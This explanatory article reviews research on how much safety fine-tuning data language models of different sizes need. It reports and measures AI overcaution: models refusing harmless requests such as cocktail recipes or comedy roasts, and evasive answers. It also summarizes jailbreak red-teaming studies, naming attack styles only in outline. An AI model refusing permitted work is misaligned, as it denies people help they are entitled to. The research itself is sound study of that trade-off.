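# How model size changes the amount of safety data a language model needs

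## What does it mean for a model to need a certain amount of safety data?

Safety data are the training examples that teach a language model how to respond to harmful requests, and to harmless requests that look harmful. Once a model has learned language, developers train it on a mix of these and a larger number of ordinary examples, and they have to decide how many safety examples to include. A model trained on too few will explain how to break into a voting machine, and one trained on too many will refuse to give a cocktail recipe because the drink's name contains "bomb". Good examples are expensive because people write or check many of them, and a developer that releases models in several sizes has to make the decision again for each size. Model size here means the number of parameters, the values set during training, counted in billions (B). Meta released its Llama 3 models at 8B, 70B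 and 405B.

### From pretraining to safety data

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 model was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens. A pretrained model has learned a lot about the world, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse the ones it should.

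Fine-tuning trains a model to respond in particular ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to produce those answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from a much smaller, carefully chosen dataset.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled to show which answer is better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and a frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference that helps keep the probabilities from moving far from their starting values. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), differs from DPO in requiring a separate reward model. Developers first train the reward model to score answers as human raters would, then train the language model to earn high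 scores.

At this stage, the model trains on a mix of safety data and helpfulness data. The helpfulness data teach it to follow ordinary instructions well. The safety data contain adversarial and borderline prompts. An adversarial prompt is meant to draw out a harmful response, either openly or in disguise, for instance as a piece of fiction. A borderline prompt resembles a harmful request but should be answered. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the example of someone who wants to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. If the safety data contained only adversarial prompts, nothing in training would stop the model from also refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

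### Two error rates and three limits

Developers therefore track two numbers. The violation rate (VR) is the share of adversarial test prompts for which the model's response breaks the safety policy. The false refusal rate (FRR) is the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses. A model that answers every message with "I can't help with that" has a VR of zero but an FRR of 100%.

The two rates tend to move in opposite directions because models easily learn to refuse too broadly. When Meta's earlier chat model, Llama 2-Chat, was asked for a "Christmas crack" recipe, it replied with a warning about cocaine. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that training that suppresses unsafe answers more strongly often does so by making the model refuse a wider range of requests, including harmless ones that share trigger words with harmful ones. Sometimes a model needs factual knowledge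 to tell the two kinds of request apart. In an example from *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), acetaminophen is an ordinary painkiller and acetomorphine is heroin. A model that has not learned which is which cannot reliably tell them apart, however many refusals it was trained on.

So what is the "need"? Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, offers a definition to build on. The burden of making a model safe is the amount of a stated resource that a stated training method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a fixed target, where the target is a particular test and a tolerated violation rate on it. When the resource is safety data or compute, Canale calls this effort to target. He measures lost capability separately. Taken alone, though, a ceiling on violations is one that the refuse-everything model clears with ease, so a developer who wants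 a usable assistant has to add two more ceilings:

n* = the smallest n for which VR(n) ≤ v, FRR(n) ≤ f and L(n) ≤ c

Here n is the amount of safety data, L is the drop in score on a fixed set of ability tests, and v, f and c are the limits the developer picks.

The answer depends on all three limits. VR usually falls as n grows, so a stricter v raises n*. FRR and L usually rise with n, so a stricter f or c leaves n* unchanged until no n satisfies all three limits. The developer then has to change the recipe, perhaps by adding borderline examples, which are also safety data and so raise the count. A claim that a model needs 10,000 safety examples means very little without v, f, c, the tests, the starting model and the training method.

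### Share, count and compute

Even with the target fixed, the amount of safety data can be measured as the number of safety examples, their share of the training mix, or the compute used to train on them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a developer fine-tunes an 8B model on 1 million examples, of which 100,000, or 10%, are safety examples. For a 70B model, the developer reuses the same 100,000 but adds more helpfulness data, so the mix grows to 3 million examples and the safety share drops to 3.3%. The arithmetic in a training step grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so one pass over the safety examples takes about nine times as much compute on the 70B model. If both models only just met their targets, the smaller one would have needed the same number of safety examples, three times the share, and about a ninth of the compute.

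If the 70B model's mix instead holds 4 million examples at the same 3.3%, it contains about 133,000 safety examples. That is more than the 8B model's mix contains, even though safety data is still a larger share of the 8B mix. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that 8B models require a higher proportion of safety data than 70B models, but this doesn't imply that they require more safety examples unless the two mixes were the same size.

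The share of safety data in the training mix matters because helpfulness examples counteract over-refusal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes how the developers of a 1B Brazilian-Portuguese model found this out by accident. They raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465, which gave them 1,539 refusal examples, but kept the number of general examples the same. General data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Adding general examples to restore the old proportion fixed most of the problem. The model still refused some harmless requests, such as those from people asking how to help a friend in crisis, until the developers added more examples of helping in those situations. The effect sizes are rough because the developers tested with only 16 safety prompts and 34 over-refusal prompts. The direction is still believable, since adding non-refusal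 examples reduced over-refusal.

### Six amounts at one size: the Llama 2 experiment

Meta had published a cleaner look at the curve three years before. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and trained six versions of a model on growing portions of a safety set of about 100,000. They label the versions by the percentage of the safety set used, which is easy to misread as the percentage of the mix. Converted, the amounts come out like this:

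| Portion of the safety set | Safety count (approx.) | Safety share (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 25% | 25,000 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 5.3% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 10% |

Safety improved substantially over this range, and the worst responses gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness stayed flat, which Touvron and colleagues attribute to the already large amount of helpfulness data. Reward models scored both safety and helpfulness, and the experiment did not count violations, so it gives no VR from which to determine n*.

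Adding safety data did increase false refusals. They stayed very rare on ordinary helpfulness prompts, rising from 0.006% to 0.05%, but rose from 15% to 27% on 210 borderline prompts written to look dangerous without being so. On the borderline set, a developer with f set at 30% could have used all 100,000 examples, while one with f at 10% would have been over the limit before adding any, because the rate started at 15%.

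Individual prompts show where the change happened. When asked for "hilariously spicy roasts" to use at a comedy event, the model trained on 10% of the safety data complied, and its safety score was 0.18. The model trained on 25% declined to be offensive, offered a few mild jokes and scored 0.91. Adding more data barely changed the safety score, but the helpfulness score for the same prompt fell from 0.66 at 10% to 0.48 at 25% and 0.38 with the full set. One prompt proves little, but this one fairly illustrates the problem that, past a certain point, extra safety data makes the model needlessly cautious.

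The description of the experiment doesn't give the size of the Llama 2 model used, so the curve can't show whether a larger model's curve would have bent at 5,000 examples or at 50,000.

### Sixty thousand examples, or ten

Published minimums for safety data differ by a factor of thousands. In February 2025, Tan and colleagues at Alibaba and the Chinese University of Hong Kong concluded that optimal safety takes at least 60,000 safety examples alongside about 260,000 general ones, or roughly 19% of the total. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported that 10 safety examples got a 7B model most of the way to safe behaviour. The models differ little in size, so size cannot explain the gap.

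The amount of safety data a model needs depends partly on which prompts are used to test it. Tan and colleagues trained two chat models, Qwen2-7B-instruct and Llama3-8B-instruct, with DPO and used GPT-4 to judge what fraction of their responses to harmful prompts were harmless. Suppose the target for the Llama model is 90%. On BeaverTails, a public set of harmful prompts, it scored 95.4% before any extra safety training, so it needs no more data. On prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, it rose from 80.6% to 90.3% with 20,000 examples, so it needs at most that many. On Bal-Safe, 10,000 hard prompts from the team's own search app, it rose from 53.8% to 70.9% with 20,000 examples and 77.6% with 60,000, so it needs more than 60,000.

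The limit on lost capability matters just as much. With 20,000 safety examples, the Llama model's average on standard knowledge and reasoning tests stayed at 67.3%. With 60,000, it fell to 59.8%, and the Qwen model's fell from 79.5% to 71.0%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that 60,000 examples compromise helpfulness. If the limit were, say, two points, their own minimum would exceed it.

They then beat it with 14,000 examples, chosen by type, and a modified form of DPO that uses rewards from human annotators to concentrate training on the key parts of an answer. Both models passed 90% on Bal-Safe and kept their general scores. Since the data and the method changed together, we cannot tell how much of the reduction came from the choice of data. Outsiders also cannot check how well the figure of 14,000 would apply elsewhere, because the team reached it by tuning and Bal-Safe is unreleased.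 Still, the amount of data needed fell by three quarters when the recipe changed, so it depends on the recipe as well as the model.

Xie and colleagues tested an easier case on s1.1-7B, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. They fine-tuned it with plain SFT on one of three small safety sets, with no helpfulness data mixed in, then repeated this with 10 examples drawn from each set. The safety average in the table covers three benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of refusing). The last column is the share of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones that the model refused on XSTest, computed here as 100% minus the published rate.

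| Training set | Examples | Average safety | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 0% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 50.2% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 48.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 50.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 69.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 18.8% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 56.2% |

Training on 10 harmful requests from R1-ACT was enough to make the model refuse, but it also refused more than half of the harmless lookalikes. The full R1-ACT set also includes harmless requests, with reasoning that first judges whether the instruction is harmful, and over-refusal fell to 18.8%. With f at 20%, the model trained on the full set is the only trained one in the table that passes, but it fails on capability because its average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 21.1%. Over-refusal also persisted with the larger DirectRefusal and STAR-1 sets, so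 the small number of examples doesn't fully explain it. Xie and colleagues blame the stock refusal phrases that the model learned from those sets and repeated.

The amount of safety data a model needs also depends on what the examples have to teach. Ten examples can teach a model to refuse, but they can't teach it a long list of dangerous things. Tan and colleagues separate prompts with malicious intent from prompts that involve dangerous facts, such as a prohibited substance or a slur. Scores on the intent prompts improved little after about 3,000 training examples of that kind. Scores on the factual prompts kept rising as the team added up to 100,000 factual examples, which they interpreted as a limit of what the model knew. Letting the model look facts up and check its own answer raised the factual score from 72.9% to 90.1% without any more safety examples.

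s1.1-7B probably already had a habit of refusing that safety training could activate. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model that s1.1-7B descends from, averages 82.8% on the same three safety benchmarks, against 38.3% for s1.1-7B. Reasoning training seems to have suppressed the model's refusals without erasing them, which fits the view of Xie and colleagues that safety training of reasoning models mostly activates knowledge they already have. The starting point also matters for models fresh from pretraining, which have not yet been trained to refuse. Touvron and colleagues observed that models needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe when their pretraining text had been filtered less aggressively, presumably because they had already seen the material they were learning to decline.

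## What did the Llama 3 developers report, and do other developers agree?

Meta fine-tuned 8B and 70B Llama 3 models on a range of data mixes and reported that the 8B models needed a larger share of safety data. Anthropic had found something similar in 2022, but in models that score answers rather than write them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) gave its 8B and 70B models the same safety examples and got nearly the same safety scores.

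### The Llama 3 finding

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports the finding in one scatterplot and a few sentences of its safety chapter. The team wanted to lower VR and FRR together, and used helpfulness benchmarks to check that the models had not become worse at ordinary tasks. They fine-tuned 8B and 70B models on mixes with different balances of safety and helpfulness data, and measured both error rates for each mix. Each point in the plot represents one mix. The points for one model size show how the two error rates change with the mix, and comparing the two sizes shows the effect of the extra parameters.

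The Llama 3 developers concluded that 8B models need a higher proportion of safety data, relative to helpfulness data, to be about as safe as 70B models. They also found it harder to balance violation rate and false refusal rate in smaller models. They attributed this to larger models being better at telling adversarial context from borderline context. A model that can do this can learn to refuse a request for help hacking voting machines while still answering one about stealing the spotlight from a friend.

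The Llama 3 team ran several experiments to find the best ratio of adversarial, borderline and helpfulness examples for DPO. The best ratio again depended on model size, so they used different safety mixes for different sizes. They don't say which way the mixes differed, so it's unclear whether the 8B model got the larger share of safety pairs here too.

### Less data, or a better trade-off?

The Llama 3 team makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that a larger model needs a smaller share of safety data to reach a given level of safety. The second is that a larger model can reach better combinations of violation rate (VR) and false refusal rate (FRR), whatever the share of safety data.

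The table below uses invented numbers. The second column shows results for an 8B model trained on three mixes, and the last two columns show results for two 70B models. Each cell gives VR first and FRR second.

| Safety share | 8B | 70B that only learns faster | 70B that only discerns better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% / 2% | 10% / 4% | 20% / 1% |
| 5% | 10% / 4% | 5% / 8% | 10% / 2% |
| 10% | 5% / 8% | 3% / 15% | 5% / 4% |

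The faster learner reaches a violation rate (VR) of 10% with a 2% share of safety data, while the 8B model needs 5%. Both models refuse 4% of harmless prompts at that point, so the developer gets the same results on both measures with less safety data.

If the developer only cares about VR, the 70B model saves no safety data, since both models need a 5% share to reach 10%. At that share, though, it produces half as many false refusals as the 8B model. If FRR must also stay at or below 3%, the 70B model still meets both limits with a 5% share, but none of the three mixes works for the 8B model. The 2% share leaves too many violations, and the 5% share causes too many refusals. Saying that the 8B model "needs more safety data" would be wrong here, because more of the same data raises its FRR.

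A better trade-off can even lead a developer to use more safety data in the larger model. If a team kept adding safety examples until FRR reached 4%, it would stop at a 5% share for the 8B model but at 10% for the larger one. So the Llama 3 team's remark about proportions implies a smaller safety budget for larger models, but its remark about better balance does not by itself.

The developers' explanation accounts more directly for the larger model's better trade-off than for its smaller share of safety data. A model that is good at telling harmful requests from harmless lookalikes should make fewer false refusals at any given violation rate. That alone doesn't explain why it would need a smaller share of safety data, but borderline examples might, since they count as safety data too. Some of the extra safety data at 8B may have been there to correct the smaller model's over-refusal. This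 is a guess, because the paper doesn't break the share down.

It is also unclear whether "comparable safety performance" means a comparable VR alone or a comparable false refusal rate as well. If it means VR alone, the claims are consistent, because the 8B model could match the 70B model's VR by training on more safety data and still refuse too much. If it means both, the 8B model would also have to match the 70B model on false refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the remark that smaller models are harder to balance.

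### What the Llama 3 paper leaves out

The biggest gap in the Llama 3 paper's account is that it doesn't give the proportion of safety data for either model size, so the 8B share could have been slightly higher than the 70B share or several times higher. The paper breaks down its helpfulness mix to two decimal places (52.66% general English, 14.89% code and so on), but that table has no row for safety. It also omits the total number of examples in the mixes the team compared, so nobody outside Meta can calculate how many safety examples each mix contained.

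The comparison also omits the 405B model, the largest in the family and the main focus of the published safety results, including those for other languages and tool use. Two sizes are enough to show a direction, but not whether the trend continues beyond 70B, levels off or reverses.

Meta built its own benchmarks, with more than 4,000 prompts for each capability or language, and acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the results. This matters less for comparing two Meta models than for comparing one with a competitor's, since both Meta models presumably faced the same prompts. But the size of the gap between them may well depend on how hard those prompts were, because an easy test can hide a difference that a hard one would show. The Alibaba experiments showed that the choice of test prompts can greatly change the amount of safety data a single model needs.

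The Llama 3 team adjusted the overall mix over six rounds of fine-tuning and doesn't say which round the scatterplot comes from. This matters because they were also improving the safety data as they went. They report from extensive ablations (experiments that remove or change one ingredient at a time) that the quality of safety data matters more than the quantity. They found errors and inconsistencies in human-written examples from vendors, particularly where the safety policy was subtle, so they built AI-assisted tools to check them. They also gave the harder areas of risk a higher ratio of borderline examples. Cleaner or better-balanced data might close some of the gap between 8B and 70B without increasing the share of safety data, but they give no results that would show how much.

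I would still take the direction of the finding seriously when deciding how much safety data to use, because the developers who reported it trained the models, had no obvious reason to prefer this result, and changed their own DPO mixes by model size in response.

### Anthropic's results from 2021 and 2022

The idea that safety training suits larger models better predates Llama 3. In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that the benefits of modest interventions grow with model size, and that these interventions do not compromise the performance of large models. Their colleagues then tried RLHF, a heavier intervention, across a wide range of model sizes.

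In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to hold two kinds of conversation with a model. In one, the workers sought help and picked the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they red-teamed the model, trying to provoke harmful answers, and picked the more harmful one. The team used these choices to train preference models (their name for reward models), then trained assistants of several sizes to score well with these preference models.

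Bai and colleagues measured how training for helpfulness and harmlessness together affected scores on seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Small models got worse, which the team calls an alignment tax. The 13B and 52B models improved when they answered without worked examples in the prompt, and did about as well as before with them. The pattern was the same on programming tests. The limit on lost capability described earlier can therefore prevent further training of a small model while still allowing more for a large one. Because the training covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, the tax can't all be attributed to safety data. Bai and colleagues also note that they collected the feedback with 52B models, which may have made it a better fit for large models than for small ones.

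A smaller experiment in the same work comes much closer to the Llama 3 finding. The team trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from 100% helpfulness data to 100% harmlessness data in steps of ten percentage points. A model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because the most helpful answer to a harmful request is often also the most harmful.

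The larger preference models did better on both kinds of test and depended less on the exact proportions. When the team plotted average accuracy against the mix, the curves for larger models rose more steeply near the two ends and were flatter in the middle. The steep ends support the smaller-share claim, since a modest amount of harmlessness data took a large model most of the way to its best average. The flat middle suggests that a developer who picks a slightly wrong share loses less accuracy with a large model, which the Llama 3 team doesn't discuss.

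Bai and colleagues then tried changing the weight of the harmlessness data without changing its amount. They trained on the sum

L_total = L_helpfulness + λ · L_harmlessness

where each L is the training error on one kind of data and λ sets how heavily harmlessness counts. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cut helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in the 52B model. The gap is large, but so is the difference in size, a factor of 4,000. Going from 8B to 70B is a factor of about nine, and these two figures can't show how much of the gain falls within a step like that.

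They proposed the same explanation as Meta two years earlier. A preference model may learn to sort requests into reasonable and harmful ones and then score the answer accordingly, and larger models may be better at the sorting. The idea is more plausible because two developers arrived at it. But a preference model only has to pick the better of two answers, while an assistant has to write one, so the result for preference models may not carry over to assistants.

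### Did larger Anthropic models resist attack better?

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers attack models of 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters in open-ended conversations, without telling them which model they faced. They tested four kinds of model at each size: a plain language model; one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless; one that wrote 16 answers and kept the two that a preference model rated least harmful; and one trained with RLHF. The dataset contains 38,961 attacks, 7,871 of them on the RLHF models.

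Ganguli and colleagues used the same safety data at every model size. They trained their harmlessness preference models on comparisons from attacks on the prompted 52B model, then used those preference models to train the RLHF assistants. If larger models get more out of the same examples, the RLHF models should be harder to attack at larger sizes. Measured by the worst score a preference model gave any answer in a conversation, the RLHF models became steadily safer from 2.7B to 52B. The other three kinds of model showed no trend with size.

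After each conversation, the crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4. These ratings, however, show no clear trend with size for any kind of model, including RLHF.

Both measures have weaknesses. Three reviewers who reread 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and ratings that noisy could hide a modest improvement. The automatic score could instead exaggerate one. RLHF trains a model to score well with a preference model, and the team then used a preference model to measure the result, so a larger model's score might improve more than its ability to refuse. The team also trained each RLHF model with a preference model of its own size, so the 52B assistant had a stronger preference model as well as more parameters.

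The experiment doesn't include a false refusal rate either. The models that picked the best of 16 answers were the hardest to attack at every size, but Ganguli and colleagues observed that they tended to achieve this by being evasive. At 52B, the RLHF model matched their harmlessness score. Developers would want to know whether it was also more useful than those models, but they can't tell from these data.

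### Same safety data at 8B and 70B: Tulu 3

Ai2's Tulu 3 models provide a good comparison with Llama 3 because Ai2 built them on Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models and changed only the post-training. The SFT mix listed in *Tulu 3* (2024) has 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983 (11.8%) concern safety and noncompliance. About 100,000 of these are direct and disguised safety prompts, both harmful and benign. The other 10,983 come from a dataset of requests that a model should not simply go along with, including unsafe, unanswerable and incomplete ones. That dataset also has contrasting harmless prompts, which the developers found helpful against over-refusal.

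The 8B and 70B models used the same training mix. The table compares their average scores on six safety tests after SFT with those of same-size models trained on the older Tulu 2 mix. A higher score means a safer model.

| Model size | Tulu 2 mix | Tulu 3 mix |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 70.7 | 93.1 |
| 70B | 68.8 | 94.4 |

With the same share and number of safety examples, the two Tulu 3 models scored 1.3 points apart on safety, so the 8B model evidently did not need a larger share to reach comparable safety. With the older mix, the 70B model was less safe than the 8B model by 1.9 points. Neither gap is large enough to mean much. Changing only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples, moved the 70B model's average over all skills between 70.0 and 72.6.

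This doesn't contradict Meta, because 110,983 examples may be more than either model needed. If both models' safety scores had already leveled off, the results wouldn't show whether one needed less data to get there. The 8B results suggest that this happened. When Ai2 removed the math data, the safety examples rose from 11.8% to about 18% of the mix, going by the published dataset sizes, and the safety score barely moved, from 93.1 to 93.5. When Ai2 removed the safety data, the score fell to 74.7. An 8B and a 70B model might differ when safety data makes up between 0% and 11.8% of the mix, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a difference somewhere in that range, but Ai2 didn't publish runs there for either size.

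Removing the safety data also left the 8B model's other skills roughly unchanged, so the developers describe safety as orthogonal to the rest of the mix. Anthropic's small models had lost some capability after RLHF, but the two results are compatible because SFT on a broad mix changes a model less than reinforcement learning does, and 8B is not especially small by the standards of Anthropic's 2022 models.

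The 405B model scored 87.7 on the safety average after SFT, below both smaller models. Ai2 ran some of its tests under different settings at that size, which may explain part of the drop, but the result does not support the idea that safety from a fixed recipe keeps improving as models grow.

Ai2 did vary the data by model size at the DPO stage, for reasons unrelated to safety. It chose the mix that gave each model the best average across its development tests. The 70B model got 82,783 chat prompts that the 8B model didn't, and the 8B model got 19,890 instruction-following prompts that the 70B model didn't. The rest of the data, including the safety pairs, was the same for both. Because the 70B model's mix was larger (334,302 examples, against 271,409 for the 8B model), its safety share was about a fifth lower. A smaller safety share in a larger model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that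 the developer decided it needed less safety data.

Both models lost some safety after SFT. The 8B model fell from 93.1 to 85.5 in its final version, and the 70B model fell from 94.4 to 88.3. The larger model lost 1.5 points less, but with one run at each size, that difference could easily be noise.

Although the safety counts were equal, SFT on the same examples took about 17 times as much GPU time at 70B as at 8B. It used 32 GPUs for six hours at 8B (192 GPU-hours) and 64 GPUs for 50 hours at 70B (3,200 GPU-hours). The increase was roughly double what the difference in parameters would predict.

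### How developers choose a mix for several sizes

It can be hard to tell from a release whether safety data changed with model size. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers Ai2's other model family, lists separate SFT and DPO datasets for the 7B, 13B and 32B models. These could differ in their safety examples or, like the Tulu 3 preference mixes, only in other ways. The published practices compare as follows.

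| Models | Sizes compared | Safety data across sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 8B, 70B | Higher share at 8B in SFT; different safety mixes by size in DPO; amounts not given |
| Tulu 3 (Ai2) | 8B, 70B | Same 110,983 examples in SFT; DPO mixes differ in chat and instruction-following data |
| OLMo 2 (Ai2) | 7B, 13B, 32B | Separate SFT and DPO datasets listed for each size; the list does not itemize safety data |
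| RLHF assistants (Anthropic, 2022) | 2.7B, 13B, 52B | Same source of red-team comparisons at every size |

Meta is the only developer in the table that reports changing the safety share because of model size. Other developers' use of a constant mix is weak evidence that they disagree, because it may only reflect how they run experiments and reuse data. Ai2 tracked the progress of its SFT mix on an 8B model and ran most of its DPO mixing experiments at that size, since small models take much less compute to train repeatedly. Developers also reuse mixes from one generation to the next. The instruction mix in *Olmo 3* (2025) starts from 100,000 examples of an updated version of the OLMo 2 mix, and the paper reports mixing experiments run on OLMo 2.

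If Meta is right that smaller models need a larger share of safety data, a mix that works at 8B will usually contain enough for a 70B model. A developer who reuses it at 70B will see good safety scores and have little reason to look further. But the larger model may refuse requests unnecessarily, or the developer may have paid to annotate examples it didn't need. Reusing a 70B mix at 8B is riskier, because a share trimmed to fit the larger model could be too small for the smaller one, and the Llama 3 paper gives no figure for how much to add back.

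## Given the same safety examples, do larger models learn to refuse sooner?

Meta's finding suggests a simple experiment, which is to fine-tune models of several sizes on varying numbers of the same safety examples and record how many each size needs to reach a fixed target. Since 2023, five teams have run parts of it. In most of their results, the larger models were somewhat safer than the smaller ones after fine-tuning, but they were also safer before it. A model's family usually mattered more than its size, and in one experiment the larger models ended up much less safe.

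A model can reach a target violation rate sooner because it starts closer to the target or because it learns faster, meaning it improves more with each example. If the target is 5%, a model that starts at 10% may need fewer examples than one that starts at 40%, even if each example helps both equally. A lower starting rate often comes from safety training the model has already had.

### Egida: two sizes in each of two families

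Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, looked for the smallest amount of data that would make a released model noticeably harder to jailbreak. They collected 2,949 dangerous requests and rewrote them in about twenty attack styles, such as asking in the past tense or hiding the request inside LaTeX code. The dataset, Egida, has 61,830 prompts. Its training and test parts share no topics or attack styles, so a drop in attack success on the test part reflects generalization. For example, a model might be trained on prompts about cybercrime and hate speech, then tested on prompts about illegal weapons and health written in other attack styles.

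The team started from the released chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B. They ran the training prompts through each model, kept the unsafe answers, and paired each one with a safe answer from an unrelated model, which gave between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model for DPO. Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier from Meta, classified the test answers as safe or unsafe. When five of the researchers labeled 1,000 answers by hand, they agreed with the classifier about 78% of the time and with each other about 75% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

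Before any extra training, the larger models were clearly safer on the two harder test sets. During training, model family mattered more than size. After 1,000 examples, Llama 8B was safer than Qwen 72B, a model nine times its size. Three of the four models made most of their gains within the first 2,000 examples, while Qwen 7B kept improving roughly in proportion to the amount of data. With the full training set, attack success rates fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. The team found no explanation in the technical reports for why the Llama models responded so much better. Meta and Alibaba had both pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens and already used DPO.

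In one of the two model families, these results support Meta's claim that smaller models need more safety data. Qwen 72B had made most of its improvement by 2,000 examples, while Qwen 7B had not. Both Llama models leveled off early.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then measured false refusals on OR-Bench, a large set of borderline prompts. Refusal rates stayed fairly stable for three of the models, but Llama 70B's rate climbed steeply after 2,000 examples and passed 20% at close to 4,000. It was the safest of the four models and also refused the most harmless requests. On a knowledge test, its open-ended answers became less similar to the reference answers, although its multiple-choice scores stayed steady. The team suspects that refusals explain the change.

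With a 20% limit on false refusals, Llama 70B would reach the limit before 4,000 examples, while Llama 8B would still be below it. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's remark that larger models are easier to balance. Llama 70B behaved more like a model that quickly learns to refuse than one that is good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal counts are rough, though, because the team detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I apologize", and a model may apologize and then answer.

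To test much larger amounts of data, the team trained only Llama 8B and Qwen 72B on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, adding randomly chosen, unlabeled prompts from other datasets. At 50,000 examples, Llama 8B refused up to 35% of the main OR-Bench set and 70% of its hardest prompts. Qwen 72B's refusal rate stayed stable even with the largest dataset. This contrast looks more like a difference between Llama and Qwen than an effect of size, because Llama 70B had already started over-refusing with fewer than 4,000 examples.

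The experiment also bears on the difference between the share and the count of safety examples. The team replaced safety pairs with general preference data, in steps from none to all, and found that every mix containing general data left the models easier to attack. They recommend leaving general data out, but they based this advice on attack success alone, so it doesn't account for any false refusals the general data might have prevented.

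### What differed besides size

The developers of the Egida models had already given them an unknown amount of safety training, so the experiment measures how much more data a model needs when it already refuses most plain requests. The starting points may also differ by size for reasons unrelated to learning. Meta has reported using different mixes of safety data for different sizes of Llama 3, and if it did the same for Llama 3.1, the 8B and 70B models had different safety training before the experiment began.

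The team also used different training settings for the small and large models. The small models had a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 8, while the large ones had a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 64. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each update. One pass over 2,000 examples therefore gives a small model 250 updates and a large one about 31, each with a learning rate ten times higher. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives similar totals (the large models' is about 25% higher), but that does not guarantee equivalent training. A learning rate that was too low might also explain Qwen 7B's slow, steady improvement, but it can't be the full explanation, because Llama 8B leveled off under the same settings.

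Finally, the safety examples are only loosely the same across models, because each model trained on its own failures. A model that rarely fails produces fewer pairs, and the prompts that still get past it are probably harder. This method is sensible when the dataset has to be small, because every pair corrects a mistake the model made. But 2,000 pairs from Qwen 7B and 2,000 pairs from Qwen 72B are different datasets, so the comparison is between model sizes trained with the same method.

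### Plain DPO that worked worse at larger sizes

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) avoided several of these problems in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters on the same pool of about 8,700 preference pairs, with the same learning rate and batch size. They used "abliterated" versions of the models, from which other developers had removed the built-in refusals, so that the models would have to learn to refuse again from the new data. At each size, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of updating all the parameters.

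The researchers wanted to know whether the order of the examples matters. Standard DPO draws pairs at random. Their method, a curriculum, goes from easy pairs to hard ones. To score a pair, they let the untrained model answer the prompt, turn the answer into a numerical representation of its meaning, and compute

margin = similarity to the safe answer − similarity to the unsafe answer

A high margin means the model already leans toward the safe answer, so the pair is easy. The method divides the sorted pairs into three stages. Within each stage, it starts with the easier pairs and gradually adds harder ones. After each stage, the newly trained model replaces the frozen reference model that DPO compares against.

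On three sets of harmful requests that differed from the training prompts, the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models trained with the curriculum gave harmful responses to between 2% and 8% of the requests. With standard DPO, the harmful response rate was higher by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7B, 13 points at 4B and 29 points at 8B. At 8B, the rate was about 33% with standard DPO and 4% with the curriculum. At 1.7B, standard DPO's rate cannot have been much above 10%.

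If the target were a harmful response rate of 10%, the 8,700 pairs would have been enough for the smallest model under standard DPO but not for the 4B or 8B models, the reverse of what Meta reported. With the curriculum, the same pairs were enough for every size, so the 8B model could learn what it needed from this much data, and the adapter was large enough to hold it. The failure at 8B came from drawing the pairs at random against a fixed reference model. Kumar and colleagues suggest that larger models are more dangerous when their alignment is poor.

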